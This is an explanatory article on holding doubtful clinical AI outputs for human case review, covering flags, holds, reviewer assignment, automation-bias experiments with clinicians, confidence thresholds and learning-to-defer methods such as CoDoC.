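# Human case review of doubtful clinical AI outputs before anyone acts on them

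## What it means to hold an AI output for review

Hospitals, insurers and public health services use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to estimate risks, read scans, suggest diagnoses and recommend treatments. Some of these organisations hold doubtful or high-stakes results until a person has looked at the patient's case and accepted, changed or rejected the result. The idea is older than current AI tools. American laboratories must have a second person re-examine a share of cervical smears before they report the results. With AI, people usually call the practice "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different arrangements. *Proposed Policy Positions*, a 2026 document from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), describes it as "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

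### One patient, six steps

Daniel Osei, an invented patient, is 67, has a pacemaker, and comes to hospital for an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) a week before a hernia operation. The hospital runs every ECG through an AI tool that looks for signs of a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. For Mr Osei, the tool returns a probability of 62%. A result above 50% normally triggers a booking for a heart ultrasound and postpones the operation.

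A pacemaker changes the shape of the trace, and the developers trained the tool on very few patients who had one. The hospital has therefore set its software to send these patients' recordings to a cardiologist who is not treating them. The cardiologist opens Mr Osei's record, finds a normal heart ultrasound from two months ago and no new symptoms since, and rejects the tool's result, noting her reasons. The operation goes ahead as scheduled.

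The output here is the 62%, and more generally it is whatever an AI tool produces for one patient, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a recommendation. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) uses this kind of ECG tool as a worked example and treats its result as a prompt for further assessment, never as a diagnosis of heart failure or a reason for treatment by itself. The reviewer has to see the output, because she can't check it if she receives only a booking for an ultrasound, with no score or reason. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends in its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software that clinicians also see any missing, corrupted or unexpected input data.

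A flag is a mark, set by software or by a person, that sends a case to review. Without one, Mr Osei's 62% would look like any other 62%, and he would lose his operation date because of a false alarm. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists, among flawed assumptions about oversight, the belief that a system will hand over odd cases on its own. A system can detect high uncertainty and carry on anyway if nobody has built in a mechanism for passing the case to a person.

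The next part is the hold, which keeps people and software from acting on the output until the review is finished. If the hospital had the flag but no hold, the cardiologist would still read the file, but the letter postponing the operation would have gone out that morning and another patient would have the slot. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, contains a strict hold for a different field. An organisation that uses AI for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there may be exceptions for policing and border control.

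The next step is assignment, which means sending a held output to a named person or team with the skill, time and power to settle it. Another part of the same Act, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires that oversight go to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and with support. Without assignment, the hold itself does harm, because the case sits in a shared inbox, everyone assumes a colleague has it, and the patient waits for a decision that nobody is making. Ngwu recommends that hospitals delay launching a tool while the recipient is unclear or responsibility is split across teams.

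The reviewer's decision ends the hold. She can accept the output, reject it, or change it, for instance by keeping the operation date but asking for a repeat ultrasound that week. A decision that goes against the output is an override. In a case review, the reviewer examines the patient's record as well as the output. Looking only at the output would not have helped Mr Osei, because the fact that settled his case was in an old imaging report. A hospital must also say in advance which decisions the reviewer can make and when she must give a reason for an override. Otherwise, a cautious reviewer will tend to let the output stand.

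The last element is a record of what the output was, why the case was flagged, who reviewed it, what they decided and why. Without it, Mr Osei comes to no harm today, but when his next ECG raises the same flag, another cardiologist has to start from nothing. The hospital also cannot find out whether its reviewers are catching errors or making them. Ngwu suggests matching the amount of paperwork to the clinical risk while keeping serious disagreements between clinician and software visible for later scrutiny.

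### Why a case gets a flag

Mr Osei's case was flagged because his ECG was unlike the training data. There are five other common reasons for a flag, and they do not all mean the same thing.

| Reason for the flag | Example | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | A probability of cancer very close to the cut-off | A doubtful output |
| Input unlike the training data | A scan taken after surgery has changed the anatomy | A doubtful output |
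| Disagreement between readers | A radiologist marks a suspicious area and the AI tool marks none | A mistake by one of the two |
| High predicted risk | A patient with one of the highest overdose scores in the clinic | A patient in danger |
| High-stakes action | A recommendation to stop a drug or refuse a treatment | A high price if the output is wrong |
| Random selection | One in every ten results that raised no other flag | Nothing about this patient; it tests the other flags |

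Proposals for clinical AI often mention low confidence and unfamiliar input together. *From image to insight*, a paper on heart ultrasound, proposes that software send both kinds of case to mandatory expert review. The two need separate flags because a model can report high confidence on a kind of image that was absent from its training data. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* gives examples of unfamiliar input from cancer treatment: unusual anatomy, changes after an operation, poor-quality images, and rare forms of disease.

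The most important distinction is between flagging a doubtful output and flagging a patient in danger. Hospital laboratories, which use fixed rules rather than AI, keep the two apart quite well. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish laboratory whose software releases ordinary blood results automatically. A result that breaks any rule goes to a specialist, along with the name of the rule. Most of the rules are designed to detect errors. One holds a direct bilirubin higher than the total bilirubin, which is impossible because direct bilirubin is part of the total. Another holds a potassium result that differs by more than 14.4% from one in the previous 90 days. A third holds a potassium above 7 mmol/L if it occurs with, for example, a low calcium, because that pattern suggests contamination by EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes.

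The laboratory handles critical values, which are results that signal danger if true, in a different order. The clinician hears the result first, and the specialist verifies it afterwards. This is sensible because a potassium of 7.2 may come from the wrong tube or from a patient whose heart is about to fail, and in the second case checking first would delay treatment. Holding a doubtful output usually causes some delay, but if the output warns of a patient in danger, that delay can cause serious harm.

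A reviewer's override rate means little unless one knows whether the cases were flagged because the AI output was doubtful or because the patient was at high risk. Clinical programmes use both kinds of flag. Opioid and sepsis scores identify patients in danger, while breast screening sends disputed readings to a panel. If a cardiologist accepts 95% of the outputs in a queue of doubtful ones, somebody should ask how closely she is looking. The same rate in a queue of high-risk patients may only mean that the tool is good at finding them.

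Flagging only high-risk patients also means that nobody reviews the patients with low scores, who include the missed cases. The remedy is to review an audit sample, a set of unflagged cases picked at random. US rules on cervical smears, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), have required something similar for years. A supervisor must confirm every smear that a screener reads as abnormal. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the smears read as negative, chosen at random and including some from women with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer, before it reports those results. These negatives are therefore held for review even though nothing about most of them looks wrong.

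### Who looks, and when

"Human in the loop" can mean either that the treating clinician sees the output and decides alone, or that a separate reviewer must clear it before it is used in the patient's care. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use the term for both, since in both a member of staff reviews the output before anyone uses it. They reserve "human on the loop" for systems that act first and have people check afterwards. But whether the treating clinician or a separate reviewer checks a doubtful output matters too much for safety to use one term for both.

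Leaving the matter to the treating clinician is the simplest arrangement, because it adds no queue and the person deciding has met the patient. But it also turns the doctor "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", in the words of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), on top of their other clinical work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may mean an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding it means extra documentation, a worried patient to reassure, and liability for a late cancer diagnosis if the software is right. The doctor may well be correct about the cyst, but the extra work and legal exposure make it easier to agree with the tool.

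A separate reviewer, like Mr Osei's cardiologist, has only this job and is less exposed to the clinic's time pressure. However, this arrangement requires more staff and delays decisions. The reviewer also works from the record rather than the patient, so she misses anything nobody wrote down. The arrangement suits decisions that can wait a few hours or days, but it works poorly in emergencies. A hurried review by the treating clinician is hardly better in those cases. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to independently review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is critical and time-sensitive.

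An AI output is not held if staff review it only after the software has acted. The software books the appointment or makes the phone call, and staff later look at selected cases. Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether staff using such systems find errors while they can still be corrected. The answer is nearly always yes for a reminder call to the wrong patient, but it may be no for a drug the patient has already swallowed. Poursoltan and colleagues also point out that more automation is not necessarily the goal, and that review before action may permanently remain the right arrangement for many uses.

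### How a review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Mr Osei's cardiologist would have shown this bias if she had seen the 62%, glanced at the trace, thought it looked a little odd, and agreed with the tool without opening the old ultrasound. The FDA calls following incorrect advice like this an error of commission. A clinician can also make an error of omission by failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, such as not ordering a heart ultrasound for a breathless patient.

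Under-reliance is the opposite error, which is rejecting or ignoring correct automated advice. For example, after dismissing nine false alarms in a morning, the cardiologist might dismiss the tenth ECG after checking only the pacemaker note, even though this patient's heart really is failing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* links this habit to clinicians who find algorithmic advice less trustworthy or feel that it constrains their judgement. A reviewer with this habit makes the system worse than having no review, because she removes correct outputs that would have helped someone.

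*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, sorts responses to advice into four kinds, by whether the advice was correct and whether the person accepted it. The same scheme can be used for case review, but it is harder to apply. The experimenters knew which faces matched, while a hospital often learns whether an output was right only months later, or never. It may never learn if, for instance, the reviewer's decision meant that the patient did not have the test that would have settled the question.

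A nominal review is recorded as done but had no realistic chance of changing the decision. If a cardiologist is given 90 held ECGs in the last half hour of her shift, on a screen where the only button reads "confirm", she has 20 seconds for each and no way to reject any. By contrast, the cervical smear rules limit a screener to 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes a slide, and forbid laboratories to treat that maximum as a target. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that oversight of medical AI often becomes this kind of cursory approval, and they blame time pressure and institutional constraints as well as automation bias.

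*UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that a decision falls outside the UK's rules on automated decisions if a person reviews it and has the discretion to alter it, and that "simply rubber-stamping" the machine's result does not count. A review can be just as ineffective when reviewers lack power as when they lack time. The EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set school grades in 2020. An external advisory group existed, but it could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

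The entry "reviewed, agreed" in a patient's file could come from a cardiologist who studied the case for ten minutes and agreed for good reasons, one who trusts the software too much, or one who had only 20 seconds and a single button. These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. Poursoltan and colleagues similarly point out that when clinicians mostly act in line with a tool's risk estimates, they may be relying on it sensibly or too much. More training might help the cardiologist who trusts the software too much, but it would not help the one with 20 seconds and a single button, because only the hospital can change those conditions.

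## What clinicians do with wrong AI advice when nobody else reviews it

If a hospital has no separate reviewer, the treating clinician is the only person who can catch a wrong AI output before it affects a patient. Researchers test how well clinicians do this by giving them cases with known answers and AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Nearly all of these experiments use invented or past patients, presented on a screen.

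Two of the best-known experiments date from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. In the other experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove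 the effect, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026).

A tool can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. A hospital that reviewed only flagged cases would never see these omission errors.

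### Planted errors and AI-trained doctors

One possible remedy is to teach doctors how AI tools fail. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to judge their answers critically. The team released the trial as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

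Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they chose, ChatGPT's recommendation for each case. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Roughly 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

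Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians with error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 44 participants, but even the low end of that interval would mean one more wrong top diagnosis in every ten cases.

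These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were fine. If physicians in that group did as well on those three cases as the other group did, they scored about 62% on the three cases with flawed advice. Their scores were also much more spread out (a standard deviation of 30.5 against 19.7), as one would expect if some answers got much worse and others were unaffected.

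The training did not prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. In June 2026 the same research group turned to another possible defence, a warning nudge, in a trial with 72 physicians.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same damage

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied in *NEJM AI* in 2026 that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, the physicians in Pakistan might have done just as badly if the same wrong diagnoses had come from a respected colleague, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for their mistakes.

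The trial cannot settle this, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether it was right. It lacked a group that received the same wrong diagnoses labelled as coming from a human. Comparing that group with the physicians who got wrong advice from ChatGPT would show whether the problem is advice in general or something specific to trusting a machine. A group with no advice would show how much of the gap between the trial's two groups came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping.

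In an older experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all of the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

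Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy among both radiologists and other physicians, and labelling it as coming from an AI made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed every case with wrong advice, while 28% and 17% diagnosed all of those cases correctly. These results favour Zwaan and her co-authors. However, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reused the materials with only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

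The dispute matters for choosing a remedy. Making doctors more sceptical of AI may not be enough, because the radiologists in the 2021 experiment were already sceptical. They rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI, yet the label made no difference to how well they diagnosed. Gaube and colleagues suspect that much of the harm comes from the order of events. Doctors usually take a first look themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software may offer a diagnosis before they have formed a view, and they then look for signs that fit it. A separate reviewer who reads the output before the patient's record runs the same risk.

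### Doctors who improved on poor advice

The most encouraging results come from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians how they would treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over the next four hours. The main choices were how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

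The advice came from a real model and contained no planted errors. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases in its records, calculates the in-hospital death rate for each treatment they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' choices, but not in some kinds of complicated case. The researchers deliberately picked six complicated cases for the experiment. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing any AI output.

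Always following the model's single recommendation would have led doctors to one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors deciding without AI. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped, but the advice clearly did not lower doctors' performance to the model's level.

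The AI's advice still influenced the doctors. With the recommendation on screen, they chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. In many other decisions they followed the recommendation only in part, for example by accepting the model's advice on fluids but changing its advice on vasopressors. This helped when the recommendation was poor, because plans close to it were far more likely to be among the best than plans further away. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient, and one "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

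Contrary to their theory, Sivaraman and colleagues also found that doctors thought less independently when the software gave softer advice instead of naming one answer. Doctors chose well 47.9% of the time when they saw a list of options to consider, and 42.9% of the time when they saw a list of options to avoid. Some found the lists confusing.

One likely reason these doctors coped so much better than the physicians in Pakistan is that a doctor can keep one part of a treatment plan and change another, which is harder to do with a diagnosis. The errors were also different in kind. A model's own mistakes in a difficult case may look odd to a specialist, while an error that a researcher has planted may be quite plausible. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

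### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many newer tools show the sources behind an answer so that doctors can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The study's tool, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it, and finally kept or changed their own answer. Here too, the wrong answers were real model errors, not ones planted by the researchers.

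With CORA, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study design can't show how much of the gain came from CORA and how much from having a second look.

In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have read the passages more generously. Still, the result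 fits with Jabbour's finding about explanations, and it gives some reason to doubt that visible sources can substitute for a second reviewer.

The same data contain more errors in the other direction. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt the correct answer. Physicians gave in to CORA's mistakes 17 times. Under-reliance was far more common mainly because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. Readers in breast screening also sometimes reject correct AI flags. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians who used GPT-4 gained so little from it, but one possible reason is that they ignored good suggestions.

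### Sixty patients and the same mistaken belief

In all of these experiments, the doctors judged cases without learning how they turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a bad tool from its results, as one might hope they would in real practice. Its two experiments, with 223 physicians in total, found little sign that they did.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians still gave the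 drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still followed the labels, giving the drug to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but they rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

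Part of the trouble is that believing the label changes the evidence a doctor sees. A physician who gives the drug to 78% of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees most of the treated patients get better and has only six or seven untreated ones to compare them with, so the drug seems to work. A favourable attitude to AI made no detectable difference in the first experiment, the only one that measured it. The group had also seen the same pattern among ordinary internet users in an earlier study that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, which further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

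The task was very artificial. The label was the only thing the physicians knew about a patient, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Trusting the AI at the start was therefore reasonable, but still trusting it after 60 patients is harder to defend. Real doctors know more about each patient, but they also get slower and less complete feedback.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning tool, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez observes that clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a tool's performance across a population. A hospital has to compare results across many patients, including those for whom the tool raised no alert, to find out that it is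 failing.

### Checking a draft before it goes out

When doctors use AI to draft replies to patients, no message goes out until the doctor has read it and pressed "send". In principle, each draft is held for human review, but the reviewer is the busy doctor whose workload the software is supposed to reduce.

Biro and colleagues simulated this arrangement in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

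When a draft reply contained an error, the physicians let it through roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, even though they had full power to change the text. The figures do not measure how many mistakes the same physicians would have made if they had written the replies themselves, and tired doctors certainly make some. But the figures are a good reason not to count pressing "send" as proof that somebody has checked the message.

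### From the screen to the ward

The table shows why it would be wrong to treat a number from one of these experiments as the risk in a real clinic.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | Correct suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues, diagnosis | 3 of 6 in the flawed group | Other physicians with error-free advice |
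| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2 of 8 | Correct advice, and the same advice under a human label |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, sepsis | About two-thirds of single recommendations were not among the best treatments | Decisions without AI |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | About 13% of answers | The physicians' own first answers |
| Vinas and colleagues, invented drug | The labels carried no information | Patients with the opposite label |
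| Biro and colleagues, message drafts | 4 of 18 | No comparison group |

Researchers need many errors in these experiments because otherwise they would have to recruit thousands of doctors to observe a few mistakes. Sánchez notes that the AI in the mammogram experiment erred far more often than systems in clinical use. A tool that errs in one case out of a hundred will do much less total damage, even if doctors accept every error. But doctors may be worse at catching rare errors. AHRQ warns that clinicians who work with a highly reliable tool may become less vigilant over time and miss the few mistakes it makes. A 20-minute experiment full of errors gives them little chance to become complacent.

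A vignette also removes much of what doctors rely on. They cannot examine the patient, order another test or wait until the next morning to see whether a fever has gone down. They also don't have a full waiting room, and no patient suffers if they are wrong. Some of these differences probably make doctors do worse in the experiments than in real practice and others make them do better, and it is hard to say which matter more.

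There is a little evidence from live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which the researchers checked whether a chatbot's help changed doctors' clinical notes. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from the notes of those who did not. The diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers see this as evidence against doctors simply copying the chatbot's output, which is somewhat reassuring. However, an average over all consultations shows very little about the few in which the chatbot was wrong.

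None of these studies compares completed case reviews with skipped ones in live care. The only experiment with any review step is the message simulation, where doctors could edit each draft before it was "sent". The experiments show that a clinician working alone will miss many wrong outputs, which is a reason to want a second person, but they don't show whether the second person would catch them. To find out, a hospital like Mr Osei's could send a random half of its flagged ECGs to a cardiologist for case review and the other half straight to the treating team, then count the needless postponements and missed cases of heart failure in each group.

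## How software picks the cases to hand to a clinician

A hospital has to decide which outputs to hold for review before it can compare reviewed cases with unreviewed ones. Staff can flag cases by hand, but when a tool produces thousands of outputs a month, software has to do most of the choosing. The simplest method uses the tool's own confidence scores.

### Where to set the threshold

A diagnostic tool usually calculates a probability for each possible answer and uses the highest as its confidence score. Software releases outputs that score above a cut-off, called the confidence threshold, and holds those that score below it. For a yes-or-no question like Mr Osei's, low confidence means a probability close to 50%. A hospital that held every ECG result between 40% and 60% would have released his, at 62%, without its separate rule about pacemakers.

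Raising the threshold catches more errors but also raises the hold rate, the share of all outputs that go to review. Every error gets through at a threshold of zero, while at 100% clinicians review nearly everything and the tool saves them no work. Between these extremes, the share of errors caught at a given hold rate depends on how well the score separates wrong outputs from right ones.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads short orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi or Punjabi and sorts each into one of six categories, such as spinal, hip or "unknown". The researchers tried six thresholds for holding a note for review, from 0.50 to 0.75, on a separate set of notes. They chose 0.60 as the best balance between accuracy and review workload, and fixed it before the final test. The software also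 holds a note if the predicted category does not fit a physician-reviewed list of symptoms, or if the language looks unreliable, for instance because it mixes scripts in an unusual way.

In the final test, the tool sorted 5,000 notes and got about 1,425 wrong. The software held 27.7% of them.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for review | 524 | 861 | 1,385 |
| Released | 3,051 | 564 | 3,615 |
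| Total | 3,575 | 1,425 | 5,000 |

Holding 1,385 notes at random would have caught about 395 errors, so the flags caught more than twice as many as chance would. Ali and colleagues also tried a version that used only the confidence score. It held 25% of the notes, and 80.2% of the ones it released were right, so it let through about 743 errors. Adding the other two rules meant reviewing 135 more notes and releasing roughly 180 fewer errors.

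The same tool was right on 87.9% of the full test data but only 71.5% of these 5,000 notes, which were supposed to be a random sample of that data. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The test's figures illustrate the arithmetic, but a hospital should not expect to see them in its own queue.

### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Holding 861 wrong outputs does not correct them. That depends on the reviewer, who may also change some of the 524 outputs that were right. Let c be the share of wrong held outputs that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right held outputs that the reviewer spoils by replacing them with a wrong answer. After review, the number of errors is

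564 + 861(1 − c) + 524s.

Without any review it is 1,425, or 564 + 861. The hold therefore reduces errors only if

861c > 524s.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. The 564 released errors don't affect this comparison because the reviewer never sees them.

Review can reduce errors in this queue even if reviewers make many mistakes, because most of the outputs in it are wrong. For illustration, Ali and colleagues assume that reviewers would correct 70% of the errors they see, or about 603. At that rate, even a reviewer who spoiled all 524 right outputs would leave slightly fewer errors than no review at all. No clinician reviewed the held notes, so the actual c and s are unknown. Correcting is also harder with six categories than with a yes-or-no answer, because a reviewer who rightly rejects "hip" may choose "bone" when the answer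 is "spinal".

The condition gets much stricter when the tool is good. Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 outputs for review and only 100 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the errors fixes 70 outputs, but spoiling 8% of the 900 correct ones would cancel that benefit. If a hospital upgrades its tool and keeps the old hold rate, review can therefore go from useful to harmful even though the reviewers work as well as before.

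Real queues vary a lot in this respect. *Improving the Reliability of Medical Diagnostic Models through Rule-Based Decision Deferral* (Bereska, Marquering and colleagues, 2023) used fixed rules to hold the doubtful decisions of VasQNet, a diagnostic model. Of the 31 decisions held, 17 would have been wrong and 14 right, so the condition is 17c > 14s. The reviewer would have to be a little more careful than the orthopaedic one, though 31 decisions are too few to conclude much.

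The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If a missed cancer does ten times the harm of a needless scan, each correction and each spoiled answer should be weighted by the harm it prevents or causes. The condition also leaves out the harm from delay and the cost of reviewers' time, so a hold must meet it to be worthwhile, but meeting it may not be enough.

In other words, the reviewer must be right on more of the held cases than the tool was. That condition is easy to meet for the held orthopaedic notes, because the tool was right on only 38% of them. Confidence thresholds don't guarantee that it will be met, because they select cases where the tool's confidence is low, whether or not a reviewer would do better. A blurred scan may be as hard for the radiologist to read as for the tool, and then holding it gains nothing.

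### Modelling the clinician as well as the tool

Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the clinician's ability into account. The software is trained on past cases that include the tool's output, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, and it learns when the clinician is more likely than the tool to be right. An early version for clinical use is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a 2022 preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, mostly from Google and DeepMind, described the method, and the journal version followed in July 2023.

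CoDoC starts with past patients' records, which include the AI tool's confidence score, the clinicians' conclusion, and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test. It estimates how the scores are spread among patients with and without the disease, separating the cases clinicians judged correctly from those they got wrong. Because there may be only a few dozen patients with the disease, it smooths these estimates so that one unusual case does not distort them. It then calculates whether clinicians or the tool would do better at each possible score, using a weight the hospital chooses for how much finding disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. CoDoC hands a case to clinicians if they would do better at that score.

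The diagnostic tool scores each new scan, and CoDoC uses only that score to decide who reads it. If clinicians are more accurate than the tool on scans with that score, they read the scan in the usual way, without seeing any AI output. Otherwise the tool's answer is used and no person reads the scan. CoDoC needs no access to the tool's inner workings and no changes to the tool, which regulators or manufacturers may forbid.

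Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, where two readers normally examine each mammogram and a further opinion may decide the result. When CoDoC deferred to this whole process, the combination found about the same share of cancers as the readers alone (68.3% against 67.6%). Callbacks for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings from an average of 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the mammogram-reading tool was less reliable, although it had no information about age.

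With plenty of past cases to learn from, the learned rule gave nearly the same results as the simpler method of searching directly for the best thresholds. It did better when past cases were scarce, as in one American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial tuberculosis screening tools, using chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh. For three of the tools, deferring some cases to radiologists reduced false alarms without missing significantly more tuberculosis. Deferring did not help the two best tools. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by tuning it on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, but this made almost no difference. These two tools were so much better than the radiologists that there was hardly any score at which deferring would have corrected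 more errors than it introduced. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before hiring reviewers.

All of these results come from simulations. Google DeepMind (2023) describes its test as taking place in a "hypothetical medical setting". The researchers combined the tools' scores with decisions that readers had already made, often years earlier. Those readers did not know that software would later select some of their cases, and the simulations assume that they would have read the scans the same way if they had known.

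### Three choices instead of two

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (September 2026), Sun, Strong and Noble tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. They describe this as the first test of the method on real medical readings, although CoDoC had also used readers' recorded decisions. For each of 14 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a fracture, the software chose between the AI tool's answer and the radiologists'.

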